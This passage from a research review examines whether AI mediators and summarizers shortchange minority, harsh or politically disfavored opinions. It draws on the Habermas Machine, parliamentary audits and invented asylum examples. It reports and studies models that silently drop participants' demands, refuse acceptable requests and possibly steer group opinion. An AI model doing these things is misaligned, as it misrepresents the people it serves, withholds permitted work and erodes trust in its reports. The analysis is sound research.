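Both minorities scored lower than everyone else. The self-reported minority scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers applied the program's definition of a minority to all ten questions and found an average gap of 0.0364, with every model between 0.031 and 0.040. When they split the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes, the gap was 0.0011, so the lower scores were not a side effect of comparing a small group with a large one.

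These scores run from 0 to 1, but people had rated the summaries from 1 to 5. To combine those ratings with the comparisons between summaries, the researchers put everything on a scale from −1 to 7 and then compressed it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{rating} + 1}{8}$$

A gap of 0.0364 therefore equals $0.0364 \times 8$, or about 0.29 of a rating point, the same as if roughly three in ten people with unusual opinions had rated the summary one point lower. The largest self-reported gap, 0.08, equals about 0.64 of a point. For comparison, the average overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.072.

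The random split shows that the gap is real, but the gap may not be a fault in the summaries. An opinion that differs from most others will also tend to differ from a good summary of them, and a policymaker may not need to read every unusual opinion, such as the one that mentions kombucha. The audit had no human-written summaries for comparison, so it can't show how much a careful official would leave out. The judge might also be less accurate for unusual opinions, since its training data contained few of them.

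The two minorities barely overlapped. People who called themselves a minority often wrote fairly ordinary things but expressed uncertainty or isolation. The researchers suggest that models overlook them because they write less confidently or clearly. This seems plausible, but the researchers did not test it by rewording the same opinion more confidently.

### How a numerical loss can look political

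Suppose a town receives 100 comments on closing its high street to cars, 85 in favor and 15 against. The model that summarizes them has no political lean but tends to repeat common points and skip rare ones. We can model this by giving each side space in proportion to the square of its number of comments. The supporters' weight is $85^2 = 7{,}225$ and the opponents' is $15^2 = 225$, so the opponents get about 3% of the summary, although they wrote 15% of the comments.

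An auditor could measure this with a formula from Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*. Write $T_L$ and $T_R$ for the left's and right's shares of the source texts, and $S_L$ and $S_R$ for their shares of the summary. The bias is

$$d = \frac{(T_L - T_R) - (S_L - S_R)}{2}$$

A negative result means the summary favors the left more than its sources do. If closing the street counts as the left-wing position, the bias is $(0.70 - 0.94)/2 = -0.12$, which looks like a left lean. In a second town, where 15 people want the closure and 85 oppose it, the same summarizer produces a bias of $+0.12$, which looks like a right lean.

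If the left-wing position is the majority in eight out of ten towns, the average bias is about $-0.07$. An auditor who reported only this average would conclude that the summarizer leaned left, although it had responded only to the size of each side.

Comparing towns with opposite majorities separates the model's political lean from the loss a group suffers by being outnumbered. Suppose the bias is $-0.15$ where the left is the majority and $+0.09$ where the right is. Half the sum, $-0.03$, estimates the political lean, and half the difference, $0.12$, estimates the loss from being outnumbered. A different model might reduce the lean, but reducing the loss would need a rule about how summaries treat minority views.

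The formula also assumes that the space given to each side should be proportional to the number of people on it. If the first town's summary gave each side half the space, the bias would be $+0.35$, far worse by this standard than leaving out the dissenters almost entirely. An official who wants to hear every serious argument might still prefer the equal split.

The gap for unusual opinions is better explained by how few people hold them than by their politics. On the tariff question, the program picked outliers from both sides and from the neutral group, so a preference for one side wouldn't easily explain the loss. But the researchers did not report whether outliers on one side lost more than those on the other, so a smaller political effect is still possible. Opinions held by few people don't always lose out, since the Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minority opinions more than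 their proportional weight.

### Evidence of a political loss

Huang and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of small models from before the chatbot era: GPT-2, BART and T5. The models summarized collections of left- and right-leaning tweets, including evenly balanced ones. Most of the models were biased from pretraining, and ordinary fine-tuning on tweet summaries increased the bias. Updating only a small part of the model caused less bias, provided the training data covered varied topics. The bias favored left-of-center posts, as Cunningham and colleagues note. This result is mainly of historical interest because current systems are so different.

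In the more recent European Parliament audit, Cunningham and colleagues adjusted for speaking order and found that summaries represented left-of-center parties more fully than others, especially in the Claude models. The parties differed mainly in recall, so the bias was in how much of their views the summaries included rather than in how accurately they reported them. In Phi-4, single-pass summaries left out too many speakers to compare parties, so the gap appeared only with the staged method, which fixed the order bias but not the party bias.

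Group size doesn't explain this result. If the models simply favored the largest group, the center-right European People's Party would have done best. But the comparison between parties adjusted only for speaking order, so differences in the language or length of the speeches could explain part of the gap.

The scoring tool could also have caused the party gap in the Parliament audit. Deas and McKeown found that, for most models, BERTScore rated summaries of left-wing views significantly higher than summaries of right-wing ones. Two measures of faithfulness to the source favored the right. On one of these measures, the left summary in one pair scored 0.8 out of 100 and the right summary 94.4, though neither contained a noticeable error. However, if BERTScore matches left-wing texts more readily, it would probably create a gap for every model that summarized the same speeches, and the gap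 was clearest in the Claude models.

*When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) reports a third pattern, in which summaries contain too little centrist content and too much partisan content. The researchers gave 13 open models sets of news articles about the same event from left, center and right outlets. The result resembles the earlier finding that mild opinions are the hardest for a model to preserve, and it would harm moderates even if the left and right were treated equally. But the researchers labeled articles by outlet, so a moderate article from a partisan outlet counted as partisan.

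Larger models were not always fairer. Instructions to be fair helped some models on some measures, but in all three model families they reduced the share of people, places and organizations in the sources that the summary mentioned. An organizer who asks only for balance may therefore get a less detailed summary.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, built language-model stand-ins for 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties, using their parliamentary votes and speeches from 2003 to 2023. For each of 12 later proposals, a mediator drafted a statement to bridge the positions within each party, then revised it over five rounds of feedback from the stand-ins. A faction counted as covered if its members' average rating was at least 3.75 out of 5, and all factions counted equally regardless of size.

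The mediator's statements often covered more factions than the party's own press release. They did reliably better on 10 of 12 proposals for the Social Democrats, 9 of 12 for the Greens, and 9 of 10 each for the Centre and the Liberals. They did so less often for the conservative Swiss People's Party (7 of 11) and the Evangelical People's Party (3 of 7).

Gudiño-Rosero suspects that the stand-ins captured conservative positions less accurately. The stand-ins' ratings of press releases correlated with ratings based on the lawmakers' own later speeches at 0.68 for the Social Democrats, but only 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party. This can't be the full explanation, because the correlation for the Centre was just 0.25 and its statements did very well. Using the speeches to rate the statements also lowered the Liberals' figure to 3 of 7.

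No actual lawmaker rated the statements, and parties often write press releases to project unity rather than cover every faction. The Swiss results therefore add little evidence of a political loss. The Parliament audit is stronger evidence, though it would need to be repeated with a different scoring tool and adjustments for language and length.

### Language, tone and kind of argument

In the Parliament audit, summaries were also less accurate for speakers of less widely used languages, most clearly when Claude models wrote them. Cunningham and colleagues had expected official English translations to close this gap, but neither the translations nor the staged method did. The official translations, which often passed through a third language, may have lost some of the meaning. The tool that compared the reconstructions with the original speeches may also work less well in those languages.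 Language had a smaller effect than speaking order.

Tone and length matter too. Deas and McKeown found that models used less material from passages with either very many or very few emotionally charged words, and slightly more from longer passages. People writing summaries also used less from passages at the emotional extremes, but the effect was weaker. A model may therefore use less of an angry comment or a dry one than of a moderately lively one, whichever side they support.

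None of these audits directly tests whether fluent writers have an advantage. Such a test would keep an opinion's content and length fixed and vary only how well it was written. The closest evidence is that people who considered themselves a minority and wrote hesitantly scored lower, but their opinions differed in content as well as style.

The type of argument may be a larger source of loss. *DOCKET* (2026) compares the feedback that people and models write on proposed US regulations. Procedural points, such as whether an agency has followed the required steps, made up 60% of the models' claims but only 16% of people's. Claims from personal experience made up 0.8% of the models' total. If model-written summaries have the same skew, they might drop a shopkeeper's account of how a rule would affect the shop but keep a lawyer's procedural objection to it. The researchers expect this to happen,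 but they tested comments written by models, not summaries. A direct test would count each type of claim in a set of real comments and in the summaries that models write of them.

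## Safety training norms and the wording of group statements

A mediator may also soften or drop an opinion because its developer trained it to be polite, balanced or wary of hateful content. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public documents that set out the norms each company wants its models to follow. Most of their political guidance concerns what a model should tell a user, so its effect on a statement drafted for five people who disagree must partly be inferred.

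### What the developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones and to give balanced information on political questions. It also asks Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus and, by default, to keep its own opinions on issues like abortion to itself. Its guidance on harm lists summaries, along with essays and code, as things that shouldn't be deceptive, harmful or highly objectionable.

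Other parts of the constitution discourage too much softening. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to water down a task without telling the user, and it treats selective emphasis as a possible form of deception. It wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". Fortune (2025) reported that Claude's system prompt also included guidelines to avoid persuasive rhetoric and to be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view so well that its holders would accept the description as their own. A mediator that could describe every participant's view this well would rarely misrepresent anyone.

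OpenAI's norms have changed over time. Its first Model Spec, published in May 2024, included the defaults "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the rules of the February 2025 version. Models should avoid hateful content directed at protected groups, assume an objective point of view, present perspectives from any point on an opinion spectrum, and comply with requests to transform sensitive content. The last rule presumably covers rewriting a participant's harsh opinion.

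OpenAI last revised the document on August 18, 2026. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false or unsupported premises, and clarity about a model's limits. The rules on political topics aren't on the list.

The published norms don't fully predict how models behave. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. *SpecEval* (2025) found gaps between models' behavior and their developers' written rules.

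*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI scenarios in which two legitimate principles conflict. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases, and strong divergence often pointed to contradictions or ambiguities in the written rules. Drafting a statement from a harsh opinion creates a similar conflict between representing the participant faithfully and avoiding hateful content. Two chatbots with similar written norms may therefore draft different statements from the same opinions.

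### Five opinions on asylum

Suppose five people discuss whether their country should change its asylum policy. Their position scores run from 0 (admit nobody) to 1 (admit many more people).

| Participant | Opinion | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Amira | Admit more people and let them work while they wait | 0.8 |
| Ben | Keep numbers about the same but decide claims faster | 0.6 |
| Chloe | Keep the present rules but give more money to towns that house asylum seekers | 0.5 |
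| Dan | Admit somewhat fewer people | 0.3 |
| Eve | These freeloaders are mostly lying, so take no new claims until the backlog is gone | 0.1 |

A mediator could soften Eve's tone and keep her demand:

> Some of us want faster decisions and more money for towns that house asylum seekers. We disagree about how many people to admit. One of us would admit more and another somewhat fewer. A third would take no new claims until the backlog is gone, because they believe most claims are false.

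Or it could drop the demand:

> Some of us want faster decisions and more money for towns that house asylum seekers. We disagree about how many people to admit. One of us would admit more and another somewhat fewer. Some of us also worry about pressure on the system.

Both drafts leave out the insult, so they would score about the same on a test that measured only civility. To measure the difference, researchers could list each participant's demand and main reason before anyone sees the drafts. Readers who don't know which model wrote a draft would then give each item 1 point if the draft states it, 0.5 if the draft weakens it and 0 if the draft omits it. Eve's demand and reason get a total of 2 points in the first draft and 0 in the second, or perhaps 0.5 if a lenient reader thinks "pressure on the system" reflects her reason.

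The average position score of all five opinions is 0.46, and without Eve's it is 0.55. A mediator that omitted her opinion and represented the others perfectly would therefore produce a drift of 0.09 toward admitting more people.

Endorsement ratings might not reveal the problem. Suppose all five people rate the first draft 5 out of 7, while four of them rate the second draft 6 and Eve rates it 2. The second draft has the higher average, 5.2 to 5.0, although a Rawlsian rule would choose the first. Here a civility norm and the training objective would both favor the second draft.

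*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a check called knockout regeneration, in which a model writes the text again without one participant's contribution. If drafts written without that contribution look the same as drafts written with it, it had no influence. Because a model's drafts vary from one attempt to the next, researchers would need many drafts of each kind.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, offers another test. It defines a neutral answer partly as one that as many people as possible on each side would say "fairly includes their perspective". Researchers could ask people outside the group who share Eve's view whether the statement fairly includes it, which would be more reliable than depending on her reaction alone.

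### Separating tone from politics

If a mediator drops Eve's demand, we don't know whether her tone or her politics caused the omission. Researchers could test this by writing polite and harsh versions of her opinion and of one with an equally strong opposing demand, such as approving every pending claim immediately, while keeping the other four opinions the same. The table gives invented figures for how often the draft includes the demand.

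| Demand | Polite version | Harsh version |
|---|---|---|
| Take no new claims | 80% | 40% |
| Approve every pending claim | 90% | 70% |

With these figures, the restrictive demand survives 10 points less often than the generous one even when both are polite. This would suggest a political lean, or at least a preference unrelated to tone. The mediator also penalizes harshness more in the restrictive demand, whose survival rate falls by 40 points when it is worded harshly, compared with 20 for the generous one.

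A rule against hateful content could produce that second difference without any political intent. The harsh restrictive opinion insults asylum seekers, whom a model may treat as a protected group. The harsh generous opinion might insult people who want less immigration, who probably wouldn't count as a protected group. The rule would then affect the restrictive side more on asylum, but it might affect the generous side more on a topic where that side is angry at a religious or national group.

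### What each norm would do to a draft

Civility norms would tend to remove anger from group statements. This favors people who can express their demands calmly, whatever their politics. It may also favor people who are content with current policy, since those who feel harmed by it have more reason to write angrily. There is some evidence for this effect. Röttger and colleagues found that writers seemed less angry when a model helped them, and Deas and McKeown found that summaries drew less on highly emotional passages. Neither study tested whether specific demands disappeared along with the anger.

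For hateful content, the written norms suggest leaving out the insult and keeping the demand. They also call for the model to disclose any part of the task it didn't do, but it might tell only the organizer, and Eve wouldn't learn why her demand was missing. Models may also be more cautious than the norms require. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* found that every frontier model it studied refused some acceptable requests. A refusal to draft anything would be easier to notice than a missing opinion.

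A model that tries to give both sides equal space would have a different effect, because it would favor whichever side is outnumbered within the group. If four of five participants wanted fewer asylum seekers and one wanted more, the model might write that "some" want fewer and "others" want more. It might even add an objection that nobody in the group had raised. Balance could therefore counteract summarizers' tendency to drop rare opinions, but it would also hide how large the majority was.

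Anthropic's even-handedness test can't show whether this happens, because it puts opposing opinions in two separate requests, while a mediator gets them in one and has to decide how much space each deserves. Abdulhai and colleagues found more neutral essays among heavy users of a model, but that doesn't show whether it happens either, since each essay had a single author.

Anthropic lets operators, the businesses and individuals who build services on Claude, turn off its default of giving balanced perspectives on controversial topics. An organizer who used Claude to run a consultation would be an operator. Anthropic tells Claude to assume that users may not be able to see an operator's instructions, so participants might not know which norms applied to their group's statement.

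Deference to expert consensus would mainly affect the reasons people give for their demands. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, the objectivity rule of February 2025 calls for "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources". That makes sense for a question about asylum law, but a group statement should include participants' opinions even though participants are not reliable sources in this sense. Because official figures contradict Eve's claim that most asylum seekers are lying, a model might remove it. Her demand would then appear without a reason and look arbitrary.

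This norm favors people whose reasons match official figures. Hagendorff expects it to favor the left, but people who support asylum can also rely on wrong numbers. Anthropic wants Claude to be as confident as the evidence warrants, even when that conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. A mediator can often avoid the problem by attributing the claim to the people who hold it, as the first draft does with "they believe". No published test measures how often models do this in group statements.

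The norm against taking sides should have no effect on a group statement's wording if a model applies it correctly. Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions, which express Claude's own view, from performative ones, which both parties know don't express that view. A sentence beginning "We believe" in a group statement is closer to a performative assertion, because it expresses the group's view. A model that confused the two might report a disagreement where four out of five people agreed, or avoid recommending anything. A statement without a recommendation favors the status quo, since it gives officials no reason to change the policy.

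### Before and after post-training

The most direct way to test the effect of these norms would be to give a base model and its post-trained version the same opinions and score their drafts for missing demands. No one has published such a comparison for consensus drafting, so the effects described above remain predictions.

Questionnaire studies offer a rough substitute. Hagendorff's claim that post-training introduces the political lean relies partly on *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024), in which Rozado gave political orientation tests to chat models and base models. Most of the chat models scored left of center, while the base models averaged close to the center. Rozado considered the comparison inconclusive. The base models often gave incoherent answers, and a model that answers at random will also score near the center.

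A drafting experiment would have the same difficulty. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so researchers would probably have to show it several example group statements first, and their style would influence its drafts. Post-training also makes a model better at following an instruction to include everyone. A post-trained model could therefore preserve more opinions overall than a base model while still dropping more of the harsh ones, so the test should compare harsh and polite versions of the same demand.

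The Habermas Machine experiments provide little evidence on this question, because the developers tuned the writing model on participants' ratings and did not start from a chatbot. They also screened out questions likely to provoke offensive commentary, so the system presumably received few opinions like Eve's.

### Human mediators soften language too

Softening an opinion may be part of a mediator's job. On the website Civil Rights Mediation, the mediator Stephen Thom recalls people asking him to make his written lists of complaints "more neutral". He saw their point, because his framing made him sound as if he was working for the people complaining. But he also explained that the lists were negative because they described services that people needed and had been denied. A chatbot that softens Eve's opinion faces the same choice between keeping the other side in the discussion and conveying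 how serious the complaint is.

The best-known experiment on rewording suggests that rewording messages can change their tone without changing anyone's position. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) had 1,574 people discuss gun control online with someone who disagreed with them. In some conversations, GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, suggested ways for one of the two people to reword a message before sending it. The suggestions restated the partner's point, acknowledged their feelings or made the message more polite. Writers could accept a suggestion, edit it or send their original message. They accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

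The tone of the conversations improved. The partners of people who received suggestions rated the conversation more highly and became more willing to respect their opponents' right to express and argue for their views. Neither participants' attitudes to gun policy nor the content of their discussions changed systematically.

This is good evidence that messages can be made more civil without losing substance. It applies less well to group statements, because the writers saw each suggestion next to their own message and could reject it if it changed their meaning. Eve would see only a finished statement that combined her opinion with four others. Argyle and colleagues also measured whether people changed their minds, but the concern about a consensus draft is that it may misreport the views of people who haven't changed theirs.

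A mediator could keep some of the safeguard by showing each participant its restatement of their opinion before writing the group statement. Eve could then accept losing the word "freeloaders" but object if her demand had been removed too. Participants would probably catch only some of the problems, since the writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues left most of the model's paragraphs unedited.

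### The US government's definition of unbiased AI

Governments as well as developers set norms for models. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first is truth-seeking, which includes historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

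In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, told agencies to put the two principles into contracts for language models and to ask vendors for documentation about their models (memorandum M-26-04). Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The rules apply only to federal purchases.

They could still affect public consultations, for example if an agency used a purchased model to summarize comments on a proposed regulation. The truth-seeking principle could lead a model to drop a commenter's mistaken reason, much as deference to expert consensus could. The neutrality principle is less neutral than its name suggests, because the order's main example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause associated with the left. A cautious developer might train its model to avoid that vocabulary,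 and the model might then leave it out when summarizing comments that used it. The order doesn't require this, since a faithful summary reports the commenters' judgments, not the developer's.

The effect could also spread beyond federal contracts if developers don't want to maintain a separate model for the government. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* interprets Anthropic's training for neutrality as a response to current US political demands, though the timing alone can't show that the order caused it. No one has published a comparison of drafts or summaries from before and after the order.

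The order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Disclosure would help an agency check for a political lean before buying a model. It would be less useful to people who submit comments, unless the agency also told them which instructions the model followed when summarizing their comments.

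## Opinion drift in the Habermas Machine experiments

Researchers must record a group's opinions before and after a mediated discussion to find out whether the mediator changed them. Tessler and colleagues did this with the Habermas Machine in 2023. Their experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, including more than 2,000 whose answers trained the system.

Most participants were crowd workers who discussed three questions in groups of about five, in about an hour. Before the first discussion and again after the last, they rated how much they agreed with a position statement on each question, such as "Taxes are too high".

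| Experiment | Participants | What they read |
|---|---|---|
| Main cohorts (three) | 1,692 | Machine-written statements, then revisions based on their critiques |
| Critique exclusion | 245 | Revisions written with and without their critiques |
| Opinion exposure | 372 | One another's opinions, with no group statement |
| Human mediator | 439 | One machine-written and one human-written statement |
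| Citizens' assembly | 200 | The same as the main cohorts, on nine questions put to every group |

### Machine and human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. They taught these mediators to write effective group statements. The other members compared the human mediator's statement with one from the machine, and the researchers paid the mediator a bonus each time the group preferred the human's text. Neither the human nor the machine got critiques or a second attempt.

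Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated them higher for quality. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, and length affected the ratings, but the difference in endorsement remained after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show how the machine would compare with a professional.

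Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the machine's statements to be clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The researchers say in the article's one-page summary that outside judges also gave the machine higher ratings for "perceived fairness". The detailed results don't support this, since the judges saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

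The judges thought the machine's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion. This favors the machine, though a judge who reads only a few statements may not notice a lean. In Communications of the ACM, Sætra calls for research into whether people would judge identical statements differently if they thought a human had written them. If they would, some of the machine's lead could come from the apparent objectivity that worried Cohen and Kugelberg.

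### Convergence with and without a mediator

The researchers measured convergence with a score they call group agreement:

$$G = \left|\,\text{share who agree} - \text{share who disagree}\,\right|$$

A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points, a four-to-one split scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main cohorts. If one person joined the larger side in one of every five groups, the average would rise by eight points. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

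Among people who read one another's opinions without a group statement, the score barely changed (−0.5 points, with a standard error of 1). The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited these groups separately and gave them no critique round. The rise of about eight points may reflect the extra round of thinking and writing as well as the machine's text.

Tessler and colleagues present this difference as a success for mediation. It also leaves steering as a possible explanation for any drift. If people had converged just as much by reading one another's opinions, the mediator's wording would have been an unlikely cause. The score does not measure drift, because it rises whichever side people join.

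When asked after each discussion whether their view had changed, participants said it had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of cases and had not changed in 60.3%. But in 66.6% of cases they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. So in at least a quarter of cases, people who reported no change must have preferred the machine's text to their own. Most writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues also preferred machine-written text to their own.

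People who strongly endorsed the final statement also moved further toward the rest of their group's initial views. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a good statement of common ground allowed these people to shift. Alternatively, agreeable people may both rate statements highly and change their minds easily.

### Movement toward the majority

About 77% of the rounds in the main cohorts began with some disagreement. The initial majority grew in 29–32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the initial minority grew in 20–26%. On average, participants' ratings also moved toward the majority's position.

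These figures probably underestimate the pull toward the majority. In a group split four to one, four people could switch to the minority but only one could switch to the majority, so if people changed sides at random, minorities would grow more often than majorities.

Moving toward the majority can be reasonable, since learning that most of the group disagrees with you is some reason to reconsider. But people in the unmediated groups could also learn this by reading the opinions, and agreement among them did not rise. A single text that begins "We believe" may make the majority's position more persuasive than separate paragraphs do. The critique round may also have contributed to the shift.

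### How much weight minority opinions got

To check whether the statements themselves favored the majority, Tessler and colleagues used an embedding model that represents each text as 768 numbers. For each question, they drew a line between the numbers for a plain "no" answer and those for a plain "yes", then measured where every opinion and group statement fell along it. If $e(x)$ is the list of numbers for text $x$, the position score can be written as

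$$p(x) = \frac{\left(e(x) - e(\text{no})\right)\cdot\left(e(\text{yes}) - e(\text{no})\right)}{\left\|e(\text{yes}) - e(\text{no})\right\|^2}$$

which puts the "no" answer at 0 and the "yes" answer at 1. The scores of participants' written opinions had a correlation of 0.64 with their own ratings, so they captured about 41% of the variation. By this measure, 96% of the group statements fell within the range of their group's opinions.

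The researchers then treated each group statement as a weighted mix of the two sides' opinions:

$$p(\text{statement}) = w \, p(\text{minority}) + (1 - w)\, p(\text{majority})$$

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight $w$ in the first statements was also 0.29. After the critiques, it rose to 0.36 (standard error 0.03), so the revised statements gave minorities more weight than their share of the group. If the minority's opinions average 0.2 and the majority's 0.7, this change moves the statement from 0.555 to 0.52.

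Participants seem to have welcomed the revisions. In the three main cohorts, they preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. In the critique-exclusion experiment, participants ranked revisions that used their critiques above revisions written without them, so the preference was not just due to the revised statement coming later.

The balanced weights are good evidence that the machine didn't ignore minorities, but they can't rule out a political lean. Suppose the mediator adds 0.05 toward "yes" to every statement. In the example above, where the minority is on the "no" side, its apparent weight drops from 0.29 to 0.19. In a mirror-image group with the minority on the "yes" side, the weight rises to 0.39, so the average across the two groups is still 0.29. Calculating the weight separately for left-leaning and right-leaning minorities would reveal such a lean, but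 the article reports only the combined figure.

### Nine questions put to every group

The crowd groups discussed many different questions, so their results can't easily show a common political drift. The citizens' assembly is better suited to detecting one because every group discussed the same nine questions. The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that organizes citizens' assemblies, recruited a group of 200 people that matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour in each of three weeks in April and May 2023.

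The table shows the share of participants on the stated side of each question. The political labels follow the usual left-right coding.

| Position | Before | After | Usual coding | Evidence of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Left | Strong (P < 0.001) |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | Left | Strong (P < 0.001) |
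| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Right | Marginal (P < 0.05) |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Left | Marginal (P < 0.05) |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Left | Marginal (P < 0.05) |
| *Oppose* universal free childcare from birth | 33% | 41% | Right | Not significant (P = 0.156) |
| Brexit | – | – | – | No change |
| Retirement age, value of the internet | – | – | – | No reliable shift |

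Four of the five statistically significant shifts were to the left. The two strongest, on prisons and asylum, were the most likely to survive a correction for testing nine questions at once. But five shifts are too few to establish a pattern. If each were equally likely to go left or right, at least four would go the same way 37.5% of the time.

All five significant shifts were toward agreeing with the position statement, which would happen by chance in one out of 32 such experiments. This fits the enthusiasm in the rewrites that Tsirtsis and colleagues studied. Enthusiasm could explain the shift on national pride, which a left lean would not. However, participants may have become more agreeable over the session whatever the mediator wrote. Opinion on childcare also moved slightly toward disagreement.

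The pull toward majorities might explain the shifts on prisons, the minimum wage and net zero, because most participants already supported the positions that gained support. It doesn't easily explain the shift on asylum. If groups of five form at random and 39% of people support easier entry, only about 30% of groups will start with three or more supporters. Moving toward the majority should therefore have reduced support in most groups, unless many of the non-supporters were neutral.

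The assembly had no expert testimony, and participants didn't talk to one another. The main remaining explanations for the shift on asylum are private reflection, other participants' arguments as relayed by the machine, and something the machine added. The researchers can't separate these, because no assembly group discussed the same nine questions without the machine.

### The "agree bias" test

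Tessler and colleagues tested whether biases in the language model might have caused the shifts. For each group and question, they found the median position score of the participants' opinions. They then calculated the *agree bias*, the share of group statements that fell on the "agree" side of this median. An agree bias of 0.5 means that the statements were evenly divided, and 1 means that all of them were on the "agree" side.

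If biased statements had caused the shifts, groups with higher scores should have moved further toward agreement. The researchers estimated this relationship with a regression, which in its simplest form is

$$\text{shift toward agreement} = a + b \times \text{agree bias}$$

The estimate was $b = 0.11$, with a standard error of 0.07 and P = 0.152. If both quantities are proportions, the share of members who moved toward agreement would be 11 percentage points higher in a group that saw only "agree"-side statements than in a group that saw none. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.25. A matching test of whether majority-leaning statements moved people toward the majority gave 0.058, with the same standard error.

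The researchers describe the result with varying confidence. In the results section, they say that it "argues against the claim" that model bias drove the changes. In the opening summary, they say that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI". In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues write that the analysis found "no statistical relationship". Only the first description is fair, because the test didn't find a relationship but couldn't rule one out. With a standard error of 0.07, the test would miss a true slope of 0.11 about two times in three. The true slope would need to be about 0.20 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

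### What the test could have missed

The effect of a lean on the whole assembly depends on the slope and the average agree bias, but the main article gives only the slope. If 70% of the statements fell on the "agree" side, 20 points more than an even split, a lean with a slope of 0.11 would account for about 2 points of movement. At the upper end of the confidence interval, it would account for 5 points, as large as the shift on net zero but much smaller than the 12-point shift on asylum.

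Noise in the agree bias would make the true slope steeper than the estimate. The position scores for individual opinions captured only 41% of the variation in participants' ratings. Group statements may be harder to score, since they often qualify a claim or combine several. In the follow-up, Tessler and colleagues call the measure "imperfect" because common ground often takes the form of a new idea that doesn't fall neatly between the original opinions. If half of the variation in the agree bias were noise, the true slope would be about twice the estimate. The upper limit would then be around 0.50, and the lean in the example could account for 10 points.

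The score is also a crude measure of slant, because a statement just past the median counts the same as one far beyond it. A faithful statement can count as biased too. If four people's opinions score 0.3 and one scores 0.9, the median is 0.3 but the average is 0.42, so a statement that gives everyone equal weight would fall on the "agree" side of the median. A positive slope wouldn't have proved steering either, because it could come from groups like this one.

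A more basic problem is that the same mediator wrote for every group. Regression estimates the slope from differences between groups, so it can't directly detect a lean that is the same for all of them. The effect of such a lean is included in the intercept $a$, along with everything else that moved all the groups. Tessler and colleagues therefore have to argue indirectly. If groups that happened to see more "agree"-side statements didn't move further, they reason, then the side the statements took doesn't matter, and a constant lean to one side would be harmless too.

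That reasoning is sound if the slope is accurate, but it applies only to slant that the position score can detect. Every statement on asylum could describe refugees' hardships vividly and opponents' worries drily while its overall position stayed at the group's median. Readers in all the groups might then move toward easier entry, although the agree bias would look normal.

The study's other findings give a further reason to doubt the measure. The researchers argue that the statements' content, and not just repeated exposure to the majority's view, moved people toward the majority. If so, we would expect a statement's position to help predict which way people move, but the tests found no clear sign of this. People on both sides may have moved toward a statement in the middle, or the position scores may have been too noisy to show the relationship.

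Every group in the assembly had a mediator with the same lean, so the results cannot separate the mediator's influence from that of the participants' own arguments.

### Evidence in the researchers' favor

In an exploratory analysis of the human-mediator experiment, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds that the human mediator won. This weakens the case for steering, because it suggests that convergence comes from reading a well-written group statement, whether a human or the machine wrote it.

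However, participants in those rounds had also read the machine's statement, which may have influenced them even though they ranked it second. The finding also covers only convergence, and it would be more informative to know whether opinions on the same question moved in the same direction under both mediators.

The opinion shifts in the assembly also count against a strong left lean. Such a lean should have shifted opinion on Brexit, which didn't move, and it doesn't explain why support for national pride rose or why opinion moved slightly against free childcare. A weak lean, or one limited to a few topics such as asylum and prisons, would still fit the results.

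The design also gave participants some protection. The agree bias compares each group's statements with that group's own opinions, so it doesn't depend on an outsider's idea of the political center. Participants critiqued the statements, and their critiques changed the text in the minority's favor. The model that wrote the statements hadn't undergone the chatbot post-training that some researchers blame for a left lean.

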